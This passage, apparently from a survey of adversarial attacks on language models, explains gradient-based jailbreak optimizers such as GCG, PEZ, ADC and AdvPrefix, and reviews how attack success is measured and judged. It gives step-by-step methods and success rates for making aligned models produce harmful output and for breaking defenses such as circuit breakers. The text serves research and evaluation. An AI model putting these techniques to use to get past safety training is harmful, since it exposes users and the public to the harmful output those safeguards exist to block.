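In the toy example, the copy moves from 1 to 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 and then −0.2 along the second coordinate, at which point B becomes the nearest token, so small steps that would each have been lost now add up. Wen and colleagues took the idea from training neural networks with binary weights, where a continuous copy of the weights serves the same purpose. PEZ computes all its gradients at valid inputs, so it never optimizes the loss of a mixture. But it applies a gradient measured at one point to another, and it doesn't test a shortlist of swaps as AutoPrompt does.

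On a film-review task, PEZ prompts raised GPT-2 Large's accuracy from 80.8% to about 88%. Embeddings that didn't have to match any token reached 93.4%, so restricting prompts to real tokens limited the gain even on this easy task.

### Text attacks fail and image attacks succeed

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues tested ARCA and GBDA on GPT-2, which had no chat training; a LLaMA model, which had chat training but no explicit alignment; and Vicuna, which had been fine-tuned to avoid harmful output. The attacker could modify up to 30 tokens, either before or after the user's question, and had to make the model produce a chosen toxic phrase of one to three tokens in an otherwise harmless conversation. The table gives the attack success rates.

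| Model | ARCA, before question | GBDA, before question | ARCA, after question | GBDA, after question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 12% | 84% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 1% | 61% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 0% | 8% | 1% |

The drop from 61% on LLaMA to 8% on Vicuna looks like a success for alignment. Carlini and colleagues argued that it should not be read that way:

1. If a search finds no trigger, either there is none or the search missed it.
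2. The existing searches usually miss solutions even when a solution certainly exists.
3. They do so on GPT-2, which is easier to attack than an aligned model, so they are unlikely to do better on an aligned one.
4. The searches would therefore probably fail on Vicuna whether or not it had triggers, and their failure does not show that it is robust.

To support the second premise, the team built test cases with known solutions. They took passages from Wikipedia, put up to a million different token sequences in front of each one, and recorded which token GPT-2 produced next. For example, GPT-2 almost always follows "Barack" with "Obama", but if "The first name [" comes before "Barack", it is likely to close the bracket instead. The team chose rare outputs, with a probability of one in a million, as targets. They knew each target was possible because one of the sequences had already produced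 it.

ARCA solved 11.1% of these cases and GBDA 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens as the known solution needed, they solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. Because both methods missed most of the solutions known to exist, their failure on another model is weak evidence that it has none.

The third premise is the least secure. The team tested only GPT-2 because brute force on larger models required too much compute, and a rare token after a Wikipedia passage is a different target from a toxic reply in a chat. Still, the ordering of the models in the table supports the premise. Even if all the premises hold, they show only that the question remains open, and showing that an aligned model can be attacked at all requires other evidence.

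Carlini and colleagues turned to models that accept images as well as text. Such a model converts a picture into a series of vectors and passes them to its language model in place of token embeddings. The whole path from pixels to reply is differentiable, so the team could start with random noise and use gradient descent on the pixels to make a chosen harmful opening to the reply more probable. They used at most 500 steps, and the attack succeeded every time on Mini GPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter. The Mini GPT-4 result is especially informative because its language model is Vicuna, whose weights the developers left unchanged when they added vision.

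So some inputs to the language model produce harmful output, and gradient descent finds them easily when it doesn't have to end at tokens. This does not prove that a text trigger exists. In the toy example too, the continuous space contains a point with a loss of 0, but every token has a loss of at least 1. Carlini and colleagues therefore only conjectured that an improved text attack might make an aligned model produce harmful output. They based this on the success of the image attacks and the weakness of the text searches.

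Zou and colleagues confirmed the conjecture a month later with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a search over real tokens. In their comparison, GBDA and PEZ produced none of the exact target strings and succeeded on at most 11% of individual harmful requests. At that point, continuous relaxation looked like the wrong approach for text.

### Keeping mixtures close to real tokens

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) returned to relaxation in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, using a method already standard for images. They adjusted the mixture weights directly instead of adjusting scores and applying softmax. A gradient step can make weights negative or change their sum, so the program then projects them onto the nearest valid mixture. It subtracts the same amount from every weight and sets negative results to zero, with the amount set so that the weights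 sum to 1. For example, weights of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 become 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Unlike softmax, this projection gives most of the vocabulary a weight of exactly zero. In one attack on Falcon 7B Instruct, it reduced the number of tokens in each mixture from about 65,000 to about 10.

A second projection limits how evenly the remaining weight is spread, as measured by the Gini index, $1 - \sum_j \pi_j^2$. The index is 0 for a single token and 0.5 for an equal mixture of two. A mixture of 0.75 and 0.25 has an index of 0.375, and a limit of 0.2 would change its weights to about 0.89 and 0.11. For mixtures of A and B in the toy example, this limit would keep the loss at 0.6 or above, which is much closer to the true value of 1 than the equal mixture's misleading loss of 0.

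After every step, the program takes the token with the largest weight at each position and measures the loss of the resulting real trigger. It returns the real trigger with the lowest loss, so a mixture that converts badly can't be mistaken for a success. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), which uses the same implementation, describes retokenizing the result, as Wallace and colleagues did.

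With 60 seconds per prompt on Vicuna, projected gradient descent succeeded on 87% of prompts, GCG on 83% and GBDA on 40%. The times for projected gradient descent are averages from running 25 prompts in parallel. GBDA's 40% is far above its score in 2023, but Geisler and colleagues had tuned its settings, and they judged success by matching patterns in the reply. They also tested only Vicuna and two versions of Falcon, which were not the hardest targets available.

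The limit on spread made little difference to the mean loss on Vicuna, which was 0.085 without it and 0.078 with it. That difference is smaller than the standard error of either figure. Geisler and colleagues attribute most of the improvement over GBDA to the choice of relaxation. They also report that the search could run for many steps without finding a better real trigger, so the conversion gap had narrowed but not closed.

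Hu and colleagues dealt with the gap by tightening the restriction as the attack progressed. Their method is called ADC, for adaptive dense-to-sparse constrained optimization. At each step, it limits the number of tokens in each mixture to

$$S = \exp(\text{number of target tokens the model gets wrong})$$

If the target reply has three tokens and the model gets all three wrong, each suffix position may mix about 20 tokens. If the model gets one wrong, the limit is about 2.7, so in a 20-token suffix the program allows three tokens at 14 randomly chosen positions and two at the other six. Once the model predicts the whole target correctly, each position must hold a single token. This lets the optimizer search over mixtures while it is far from a solution and requires real tokens only when the mixtures already work.

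To apply the limit, ADC keeps the largest token weights at each position, sets the others to zero and rescales those that remain. A token with zero weight can regain weight in a later step. Hu and colleagues avoided softmax because it makes the gradient for each token's score proportional to the token's current weight, so a token whose weight is close to zero rarely regains it. ADC also relies on momentum, which carries over part of the previous steps' direction. Without it, the success rate on Llama 2 fell from 96.2% to 4.0%.

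Hu and colleagues also compared the adaptive limit with fixed ones. The table gives attack success rates on 520 harmful requests.

| Tokens allowed per position | Vicuna | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 63.1% | 29.0% |
| Always 2 | 98.8% | 62.3% |
| Always 3 | 98.5% | 0.0% |
| Adaptive | 99.8% | 96.2% |

This is the clearest evidence that the success of relaxation depends on how mixtures are handled, not just on the quality of the optimizer. On Llama 2, the attack lost most of its success when it had to use real tokens throughout, and it never succeeded with a constant allowance of three tokens. These choices mattered much less on Vicuna, so a test on Vicuna alone would have missed most of the problem.

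On the same requests, GCG succeeded 53.8% of the time on Llama 2 and took 20.6 minutes on average, compared with 11.1 minutes for ADC, which had a slightly smaller compute budget. ADC did worse than GCG when it had to make Llama 2 produce an exact string, succeeding 32.6% of the time against 41.3%. ADC finds a promising region quickly but slows down once the loss is low, so Hu and colleagues added a short GCG search, which checks real tokens exactly, starting from ADC's best trigger. The combination produced 75.4% of the strings with two-thirds of GCG's compute budget.

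Researchers have since tried other ways to search the space of mixtures. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) uses exponentiated gradient descent, which multiplies the weights by positive factors and rescales them, so they never become negative. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) returns to the Gumbel-softmax trick to make GCG faster. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed new optimizers. On random target strings with equal compute, projected gradient descent and ADC matched GCG's mean loss at about 4.4 to 4.5, compared with 11 for GBDA and PEZ. The agents' best designs for that task were built on ADC.

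## What the trigger is optimized for and how success is measured

The optimizers described so far lower the loss on a target reply, which the attacker has to choose. Zou and colleagues decided against using a complete harmful answer as the target because many answers would satisfy the same request, and the one the attacker writes out may be much less probable than the others. A complete answer also fits only one request, and they wanted a trigger that works for many.

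### The affirmative opening

They targeted only the start of a compliant reply. For a request to explain how to do X, the target is "Sure, here is how to do X", and the rest of the reply can be anything. If $x_{1:n}$ is the whole input and $x^\star_{n+1:n+H}$ is the opening, the attacker solves

$$\min_{x_{\mathcal{I}}} \; -\log p(x^\star_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n})$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of positions that the trigger occupies. For a universal trigger, each request has its own opening.

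The method assumes that a model that starts to comply will continue. This is plausible, since a text that begins by introducing instructions usually goes on to give them. People who wrote jailbreaks by hand had already tried telling the model to begin its reply with "Sure". In the image attacks of Carlini and colleagues, targeting only the first word of the reply was often enough.

In text, "Sure" alone is a poor target because the optimizer can make it probable by changing the subject. A trigger that amounts to "never mind, tell me a joke" might give "Sure" a probability of 0.9, for a loss of only 0.11. Zou and colleagues therefore used a target opening that repeats the request. After the joke trigger, the words "here is how to do X" might have a probability of one in a million, which would add 13.8 to the loss.

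### Openings without harmful answers

*AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024) tested whether compliant openings lead to harmful answers. The team used GCG to attack four models with 50 requests, and counted a reply as harmful only if it was complete, on topic, detailed and realistic. An incomplete reply might repeat the target and stop, while an unfaithful (off-topic) one might answer a different question, as when a model sarcastically turned a request into gardening advice. The table shows the outcomes for 20-token suffixes, scored by the team's own model judge.

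| Model | Harmful | Refusal | Incomplete | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 13.0% | 72.3% | 0.0% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.8% | 45.6% | 22.1% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8% | 48.3% | 16.8% | 18.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.2% | 4.0% | 17.0% | 67.8% |

The success rates are similar, but the attacks failed for different reasons. When Llama 2 did not refuse, its reply was harmful about half the time. Gemma 2 almost never refused, but only 12% of its other replies were harmful. Attacks that reached a lower loss were refused less often but produced more incomplete and unfaithful replies, and the overall failure rate stayed above 80%.

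To rule out weak optimization as the cause, Zhu and colleagues also wrote the target opening directly into the model's reply and let the model continue, which has the same effect as a trigger with zero loss. This eliminated direct refusals but did not make harmful answers much more common, so even a perfect optimizer would often fail with this target. The team suspects that developers had trained the newer models to recover from such openings.

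*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* describes a trigger that gave the target opening a probability of over 60% on Gemma 1.1 7B, but the model then continued harmlessly. The paper also reports models that refused in their first sentences and then answered anyway. In one attack on Llama 3 that did not depend on the opening alone, the loss on the affirmative opening fell at first but rose again after the model's most probable answer had become harmful. A low loss on the opening is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a harmful answer. This is a second reason not to read a failed attack as evidence of robustness, because the search may have successfully minimized the loss on the wrong target.

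### Choosing better openings

Llama 3 rarely begins a reply with "Sure" but often begins with "Here". When Zhu and colleagues dropped "Sure" from the target, GCG reached a lower loss and succeeded more often. Their method, AdvPrefix, automates the choice of opening for each model and request. Models without refusal training write candidate openings, which are scored on how often the victim model gives a harmful answer when the opening is already in place and how probable the opening is before any optimization. The two scores often conflict, because longer openings tend to lead to more harmful answers but are harder to produce.

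AdvPrefix can also target a set $Y$ of several openings at once:

$$\min_{x} \; -\log \sum_{y \in Y} p(y \mid x)$$

Because the sum is inside the logarithm, a trigger can lower the loss by making any of the openings more likely. If two openings each have a probability of 0.3, the total is 0.6 and the loss is 0.51, compared with 1.20 for either one alone.

With a single chosen opening and a 20-token suffix, success rose from 12.8% to 54.6% on Llama 3, from 11.2% to 42.0% on Gemma 2 and from 13.0% to 24.0% on Llama 2. Using several openings raised success substantially only on Llama 3.1, from 45.0% to 60.0%. The paper's headline result, a rise from 14% to 80% on Llama 3, comes from a less restricted attack in which the optimizer generates the entire prompt without including the original request.

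With the old target, doubling the suffix to 40 tokens hardly improved success on the three newer models, and success on Gemma 2 fell slightly. The longer suffix helped much more with the chosen openings, adding roughly 9 to 15 points on those models. The same judge selected the openings and graded the final replies, which could favor the method, but Zhu and colleagues report similar relative gains with three other judges.

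### Scoring whole answers

The team behind the REINFORCE paper, which had earlier developed the projected gradient descent attack, replaced the fixed opening with the model's own answers. A judge model gives each answer $y$ a reward $R(y)$ between 0 and 1 for harmfulness, and the attacker maximizes the expected reward:

$$\max_{x} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)} \big[ R(y) \big]$$

If the judge's scores are accurate probabilities, this is the probability of a harmful answer. Sampling breaks the chain of derivatives from the reward back to the input, so the team used REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that needs only the gradients of the answers' log probabilities. For $K$ answers, the gradient estimate is

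$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} \Big[ R(y_i) - \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j \neq i} R(y_j) \Big] \nabla_x \log p(y_i \mid x)$$

Each answer's weight is its own reward minus the average reward of the others. If three answers score 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, their weights are 0.8, −0.4 and −0.4, and the update makes the first answer more probable and the other two less so. If all the answers were equally harmless, the weights would all be zero, so the method adds a small constant that pushes the search away from all of them.

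Early in an attack, random samples from an aligned model are nearly all harmless. The team therefore used up to four selected answers at each step: the affirmative opening, a random answer, the model's most probable answer, and the most probable harmful answer found so far. The affirmative loss is the special case that uses only the affirmative opening, with its reward fixed at 1.

On 200 harmful requests, the new objective raised GCG's success rate from 35% to 73% on Llama 3 8B, from 32% to 56% on Llama 2 7B and from 86% to 95% on Vicuna. Projected gradient descent also improved, though only from 17% to 22% on Llama 2. Better gradients were not the main reason for the gains, since on Llama 3, replacing tokens at random and using the new objective only to pick the best candidate outperformed ordinary GCG.

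For GCG, the same judge supplied the reward and graded the results, so the optimizer could have exploited that judge's mistakes. The runs with projected gradient descent help check for this because a different judge supplied the reward. In those runs, success still rose from 54% to 84% on Gemma 1.1 7B and from 57% to 69% on Llama 3.

The team also attacked a version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers, additional training meant to interrupt harmful output. The success rate rose from 2% with the affirmative loss to 23% with the new one. It reached 50% when the search started from harmful answers from the undefended Llama 3, but this figure covers only requests where the earlier attack had succeeded. With AdvPrefix openings and the ordinary loss, the rate was 14%. Other researchers add loss terms that suppress refusals or act on the model's activations.

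### Attack success rate

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests on which a judge decides that the attack worked. With one attack input per request, the definition that Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, use amounts to

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i), y_i\big)$$

where $f_T(x_i)$ is the model's reply to attack input $x_i$, cut off after $T$ tokens. The judge $c$ returns 1 if the reply carries out the harmful behavior $y_i$ and 0 otherwise. The result depends on the requests, the judge and even the length of the reply. In tests that looked for refusal phrases, Mazeika and colleagues found that changing $T$ could shift the ASR by up to 30%, so they fixed it at 512 tokens. A short cutoff can miss a refusal that comes later in the reply.

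Some models answer harmful requests without any attack. Meade, Patel and Reddy found in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024) that Koala-7B gave harmful answers to 32% of one set of requests with no trigger, while Llama 2 7B answered none. They therefore report ΔASR, the ASR with the trigger minus the ASR on the same requests without it. If a trigger brought both models to 40%, its ΔASR would be 8 points on Koala and 40 on Llama 2. Meade and colleagues set negative values to zero, so ΔASR doesn't show when a trigger makes a model safer.

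### The requests

Zou and colleagues built AdvBench, the most common set of requests in this literature, in two parts. One part contains 500 harmful strings of 3 to 44 tokens, and an attack succeeds only if the model reproduces the string exactly. The other contains harmful instructions, 520 in the version other researchers use, and an attack succeeds if the model makes any reasonable attempt to follow the instruction. The second test is far easier for an attack to pass. On Llama 2, AutoPrompt succeeded on 45% of the instructions but 3% of the strings.

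A language model generated the instructions, and one mistakenly treats eco-terrorism as terrorism against the environment. Many are near-duplicates. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, counted 24 that ask how to make a bomb. If an attacker optimizes a trigger on some of these requests and tests it on others, the repetition can make the trigger seem more universal than it is. Meade and colleagues used a more varied subset of 50 instructions.

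Two benchmarks from 2024, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, offered replacements. HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviors, 110 of which involve images. Another 100 come with supporting text, such as a description of a particular person, so that a web search could not easily supply the answer. Mazeika and colleagues reserve 410 behaviors for testing and forbid tuning an attack or defense on them. StrongREJECT has 313 requests. Souly and colleagues checked that leading models refused each one without an attack and that a person with internet access could write a good answer within an hour. The second check makes replies easier to grade and limits what published replies reveal.

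The measured success rate depends on which requests are tested. Li and colleagues ran nanoGCG, a reimplementation of GCG, on Llama 2 and used the same judges for two sets of requests. The attack succeeded on 37.5% of AdvBench requests and 26.3% of the HarmBench requests they used.

### Judging the replies

The simplest way to judge an attack is to check the model's reply for refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and count the attack as a success if none appear. This method can count a harmless reply as a success. For example, a request might ask how to get into a stranger's locked house, and the model might reply, "Sure, here is how to get into a locked house. First, find your key. Then turn it in the lock."

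Li and colleagues found that phrase matching counted some harmless replies as successes, including a list of baking ingredients, a syllable repeated for 256 tokens, a refusal in Chinese and a screenplay. It also missed harmful answers that ended with a warning about the law. For nanoGCG on Vicuna, phrase matching gave a success rate of 81% on AdvBench, but two model judges both rated the reply harmful in only 29% of cases. For the team's own embedding attack on Qwen3, phrase matching gave 39% and the judges 73%. Because phrase matching can overstate or understate success, no fixed adjustment can correct older results.

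Souly and colleagues measured the errors of several judges against human ratings. Five people rated 1,361 replies on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful), and the researchers used the median. In the table, bias is the judge's average score minus the human average, and the average error ignores whether a score was too high or too low. The rank correlation compares the judge's ordering of the attack methods on GPT-3.5 Turbo with the human ordering, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

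| Judge | Bias | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | +0.484 | 0.580 | −0.394 |
| General model with a rating prompt | +0.152 | 0.205 | 0.249 |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | −0.161 | 0.197 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT with a rubric | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.846 |

Phrase matching tended to rank worse attacks above better ones. Souly and colleagues explain this by separating a model's willingness to answer from its ability to answer well. They tested jailbreaks on a model without refusal training, and on GPT-4o with harmless exam questions, so that willingness to answer would not affect the results. The jailbreaks that best prevented refusals tended to produce worse answers in both tests. Most of these jailbreaks were not learned triggers, so the size of the effect may differ for triggers.

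The StrongREJECT judge scores both willingness and ability:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

A refusal scores 0. The reply about the house key is not a refusal, but it would score only 0.125 if the judge rated it 0.25 for being specific and 0 for being convincing.

Classifiers such as Llama-Guard, which Meade and colleagues used, label content as harmful or harmless. They avoid the crudest errors of phrase matching, but a reply can be toxic without helping the attacker, or give dangerous instructions in neutral language. Mazeika and colleagues instead trained a classifier to decide whether a reply carries out a specified behavior. They also tested judges on replies that refuse and then comply, on random harmless paragraphs, and on answers to a different harmful request. Many earlier classifiers failed these simple tests.

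Even good judges can become less accurate when models change. Zhu and colleagues labelled 800 replies by hand and found a success rate of about 10% on Gemma 2, where existing judges gave rates of up to nearly 40%. The StrongREJECT judge came closest to the human labels overall. The team attributes the gap to developers having built these judges on replies from older models, which mostly either refused or gave harmful answers, whereas newer models often give incomplete or unfaithful ones.

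*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026), the newest comparison, tests six judges on two sets of human-labelled replies. JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of replies in one set and 95.2% in the other. StrongREJECT came second on both sets, and the HarmBench classifier also did well. JADES wrongly counted 5.8% and 3.9% of the failed attacks as successes. At these error rates, an attack that never worked could still show a success rate of several per cent. One of the datasets comes from the team behind JADES, but JADES also came first on the other.

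Human reading remains the standard for testing the other methods, but it is slow and not perfectly consistent. Souly and colleagues spent their whole labelling budget of $2,500 on 1,361 ratings.

### Success rates and model size

Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran GCG on three models and scored the replies by phrase matching and with GPT-4o as a judge. They used AdvBench and a separate set of requests for harmful code. The table shows success rates averaged over ten runs per request. It has no phrase-matching figures for GPT-OSS-20B because the model's written reasoning rarely contained the listed phrases.

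| Model | AdvBench, phrases | AdvBench, GPT-4o | Code, phrases | Code, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 93.3% | 62.6% | 92.7% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 68.7% | 39.9% | 80.6% | 63.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | – | 4.0% | – | 12.3% |

Phrase matching gave much higher success rates than GPT-4o as a judge wherever the researchers used both. The choice of judge also changed which method scored higher in their test of a new GCG variant that sometimes accepts a worse candidate. On Llama 3.2, the variant scored 73.6% against 68.7% for ordinary GCG with phrase matching, but 37.8% against 39.9% with GPT-4o. Both differences are within the variation between runs, so neither shows a real change.

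Success fell as model size increased, and Tan and colleagues suggest that larger models have more complex loss landscapes, which are harder to search. But the three models come from different developers and were trained differently, and GPT-OSS-20B also writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of size. The 4.0% figure is also so low that judging errors could account for a substantial part of it. Mazeika and colleagues, who compared 18 attack methods on 33 models and defenses, found no relationship between size and robustness.

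## Greedy coordinate gradient

Most of the success rates reported so far come from greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the search that Zou and colleagues published in July 2023. GCG combines an affirmative target, a gradient estimate for every swap, and exact checks on a shortlist. All three already existed, and the team credits the attack's success to how it combined them. Like AutoPrompt, GCG is a greedy search. A coordinate is a variable that an optimizer can change, in this case the token at one position.

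### One step of the search

GCG runs the model on only a sample of the possible swaps. Each step has four parts:

1. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector at every trigger position.
2. At each position, list the $k$ tokens with the largest estimated decrease in loss.
3. Make $B$ copies of the current trigger. In each copy, pick a position at random and replace its token with a random one from that position's list.
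4. Run the model on every copy and keep the copy with the lowest loss.

The search draws tokens uniformly from each list, so a token's rank within the list does not matter. The published algorithm compares the copies only with one another. If all of them are worse than the current trigger, the search still continues from the best copy and the loss rises, so the last trigger of a run may not be its best.

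In the 2023 experiments, the trigger had 20 tokens, $k$ was 256 and $B$ was 512. Each step tested 512 of the 5,120 swaps on the 20 lists, so a run of 500 steps evaluated at most 256,000 of the roughly $10^{90}$ possible triggers. A given step had about a 10% chance of testing the best swap on the lists and a nearly two-thirds chance of testing at least one of the ten best. It had an over 99% chance of testing at least one of the best 50, so GCG nearly always made a swap from the top 1% of its lists.

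The exact checks take almost all of the computing time. In *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) measured 9.2 seconds per step on Llama 2 with one A100 GPU, or about 77 minutes for 500 steps.

### Why all positions compete

The one difference between AutoPrompt and GCG is that AutoPrompt chooses a position first and then tests replacements only there, while GCG compares swaps across all positions in the same step.

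Suppose a trigger has three positions, and the best swap at each would lower the loss by 0.1, 0 and 0.9. An optimizer that picks one position at random lowers the loss by 0.33 on average, even if it always finds the best token at that position, and a third of the time it makes no progress. An optimizer that spreads the same number of checks over all three positions may miss the best token at the third, but it can still find a good one there.

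Zou and colleagues gave AutoPrompt the same settings as GCG, with lists of 256 tokens and 512 checks per step. Because AutoPrompt spends all of a step's checks on one position, which has only 256 possible swaps, at least half of them would be repeats. The comparison may understate what AutoPrompt could do with better settings. But GCG also did much better in a later test in *Claudini*, which gave both methods equal compute to make five models produce random strings. GCG reached a mean loss of 4.43 and AutoPrompt 9.24.

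### One trigger for many requests

To learn a universal trigger $p$, GCG adds up the losses for several requests:

$$\min_{p} \; \sum_{j=1}^{m_c} L_j\big(x^{(j)}, p\big)$$

Here $x^{(j)}$ is the $j$-th request and $m_c$ is the number of requests in use. The search starts with $m_c = 1$. When the trigger works on every request in use, the program adds the next one and continues from the current trigger. Zou and colleagues found this worked better than optimizing for all the requests from the start.

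Each step otherwise follows the same procedure. The program adds the requests' gradients to make the lists of candidate tokens, and adds their losses to choose the best copy. It first scales the gradients to the same length so that a request with an unusually large gradient doesn't determine the lists by itself. Each copy has to be tested on every request, so with 25 requests in use, 512 copies take 12,800 evaluations per step.

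The sum can also include losses from several models that share a vocabulary. The team used this method to learn the triggers they tried on public chatbots.

### Results on two models from 2023

Zou and colleagues compared four optimizers on Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B Chat in three tests. In the first, the optimizer controlled the entire user message, and the model had to reproduce one of 100 harmful strings exactly. In the second, the optimizer learned a separate suffix for each of 100 requests. In the third, it learned one suffix on 25 requests, and the team tested that suffix on 100 others.

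| Optimizer | Vicuna, exact strings | Vicuna, single requests | Vicuna, held-out requests | Llama 2, exact strings | Llama 2, single requests | Llama 2, held-out requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 4% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PEZ | 0% | 11% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 98% | 3% | 45% | 35% |
| GCG | 88% | 99% | 98% | 57% | 56% | 84% |

On Vicuna, AutoPrompt did as well as GCG on held-out requests. GCG's change to how positions are chosen made a difference only on harder tasks, such as forcing exact strings or attacking Llama 2.

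On Llama 2, one suffix learned on 25 requests worked on 84% of new requests, but suffixes learned for individual requests worked 56% of the time. The search over 25 requests used more compute, which may explain part of the difference. The gap also suggests that triggers existed for many of the requests on which the individual searches failed. This fits Carlini and colleagues' argument that a failed search is weak evidence of robustness.

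Both models are small and date from 2023, so these figures do not show how well GCG works on current models. GCG did far worse when Tan and colleagues tested it on GPT-OSS-20B, a 2025 model.

### Momentum and several swaps at once

More than 30 later methods build on GCG by changing how the optimizer chooses swaps or what it optimizes for. Papers often change both, which makes it hard to tell how much a better search contributed.

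Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum*, changed only the gradient. Their method, MAC, makes its candidate lists from a running average,

$$g \leftarrow \mu g + (1-\mu)\, g_t$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient at the current step and $\mu$ sets how much of the earlier gradients to keep. With $\mu = 0$ this is ordinary GCG. The average should help most when the optimizer works through many requests in turn, because a token that looks good for one request may be bad for the next.

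The results roughly fit this expectation. The best value of $\mu$ raised the average success rate of universal triggers on Vicuna from 38.1% to 48.6% after 20 passes through the training requests. For single requests, it raised the rate only from about 75% to 76%. But five runs of the many-request attack with this $\mu$ had a standard deviation of 15 points, more than the improvement, and the researchers judged success by checking for refusal phrases.

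*Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Jia, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduced I-GCG, which changes GCG in three ways. First, it extends the target reply with a statement that the model's output is harmful. Second, it can make several swaps in one step. It tests single swaps as usual, then combines the seven best one after another. If the trigger is "a b c d" and the best three swaps are "x" for "b", "y" for "d" and "z" for "b", the combined candidates are "a x c d", "a x c y" and "a z c y". I-GCG tests these exactly too, since swaps that help separately may not help together. Third, it starts each search from a trigger that has already worked on an easier request.

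The table shows the effect of each change on Llama 2, using 50 requests.

| Change to GCG | Success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 510 |
| Extended target reply | 82% | 955 |
| Several swaps at once | 72% | 418 |
| Start from an easier request's trigger | 68% | 64 |
| All three | 100% | 55 |

The new target raised the success rate most but slowed the search. The better starting point saved the most steps, although that count excludes the search that produced it. *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) describes a way to make several swaps with less computation. It uses the gradient to select positions worth changing, then changes a random subset of them (about four if 16 qualify) without additionally testing combined candidates.

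### Cheaper checks

Since exact checks are the main cost, Zhao and colleagues had a much smaller model, GPT-2, do most of the screening. GPT-2 calculates the loss for all 512 candidates. Meanwhile, the victim model calculates it for a small random sample, and the program measures how similarly the two models rank that sample, with a score $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. The victim model then checks only GPT-2's best

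$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,B}{R}$$

candidates, where $R$ is a fixed reduction factor. With $B = 512$ and $R = 8$, it checks 32 candidates if the agreement is 0.5 and only about six if it is 0.9.

On Llama 2, screening with a weaker model cut the time per step from 9.2 to 2.6 seconds. The success rate on single requests also rose, from 69% to 81%, even though the screening should introduce errors. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the added randomness helps a greedy search. They judged success by checking for refusal phrases, so the speed measurements are more reliable than the success rates.

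*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) describes a method that avoids the backward pass by predicting the gradient, but keeps GCG's exact candidate checks. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so with 512 checks per step the possible saving is below 1%. The possible saving is proportionally larger when the optimizer tests fewer candidates.

### Direction before distance

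GCG's gradient estimate depends on both a token's direction and its distance from the current token. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *TAO-Attack* that a token can therefore rank highly just because it is far away. Their optimizer first keeps the tokens whose direction has the highest cosine similarity to the direction in which the loss falls fastest. It then samples from these tokens, favoring those with a larger estimated decrease in loss, and computes the exact loss for each sample.

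In the earlier toy example, the loss is $(x-1)^2 + y^2$ and the current token is at (0, 0). A token at (2, 4) has an estimated change in loss of −4, so it would rank ahead of C, at (1, 0.5), with −2. But most of the jump to (2, 4) is sideways, and it would raise the loss by 16. Sorting by direction ranks C higher, because its cosine is 0.89, compared with 0.45 for the token at (2, 4). This ranking still favors token B, at (3, 0), which has a cosine of 1 because it lies in exactly the right direction, but is too far away.

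TAO-Attack also changes the loss. In its first stage, the optimizer makes the affirmative opening $y$ more probable and a refusal $r$ after that opening less probable:

$$-\log p(y \mid x) + \alpha \log p(r \mid x, y)$$

The refusals come from the victim model's own replies, and $\alpha$ weights the second term. Once the model produces the opening, a second stage penalizes any harmless continuation it wrote, so that the search moves on to others. This addresses the incomplete and off-topic replies that Zhu and colleagues found.

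When I-GCG and TAO-Attack started from the same fixed trigger, TAO-Attack succeeded on 92% of requests on Llama 2 and I-GCG on 68%. TAO-Attack averaged 305 steps and I-GCG 604, though each TAO-Attack step took slightly longer. Most of the improvement seems to come from the new loss. With I-GCG's target reply, the new ranking raised the success rate from 55% to 65%, and replacing that target with the first-stage loss then raised it to 100%. Xu and colleagues did not report results for the new loss with GCG's original ranking, so the new ranking may have contributed to the final result.

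Their 55% is also hard to reconcile with the 82% Jia and colleagues reported for GCG with the same type of target. Xu and colleagues argue that making a model call its own output harmful works against the attacker, because it conflicts with the model's safety training.

### Where to put the tokens

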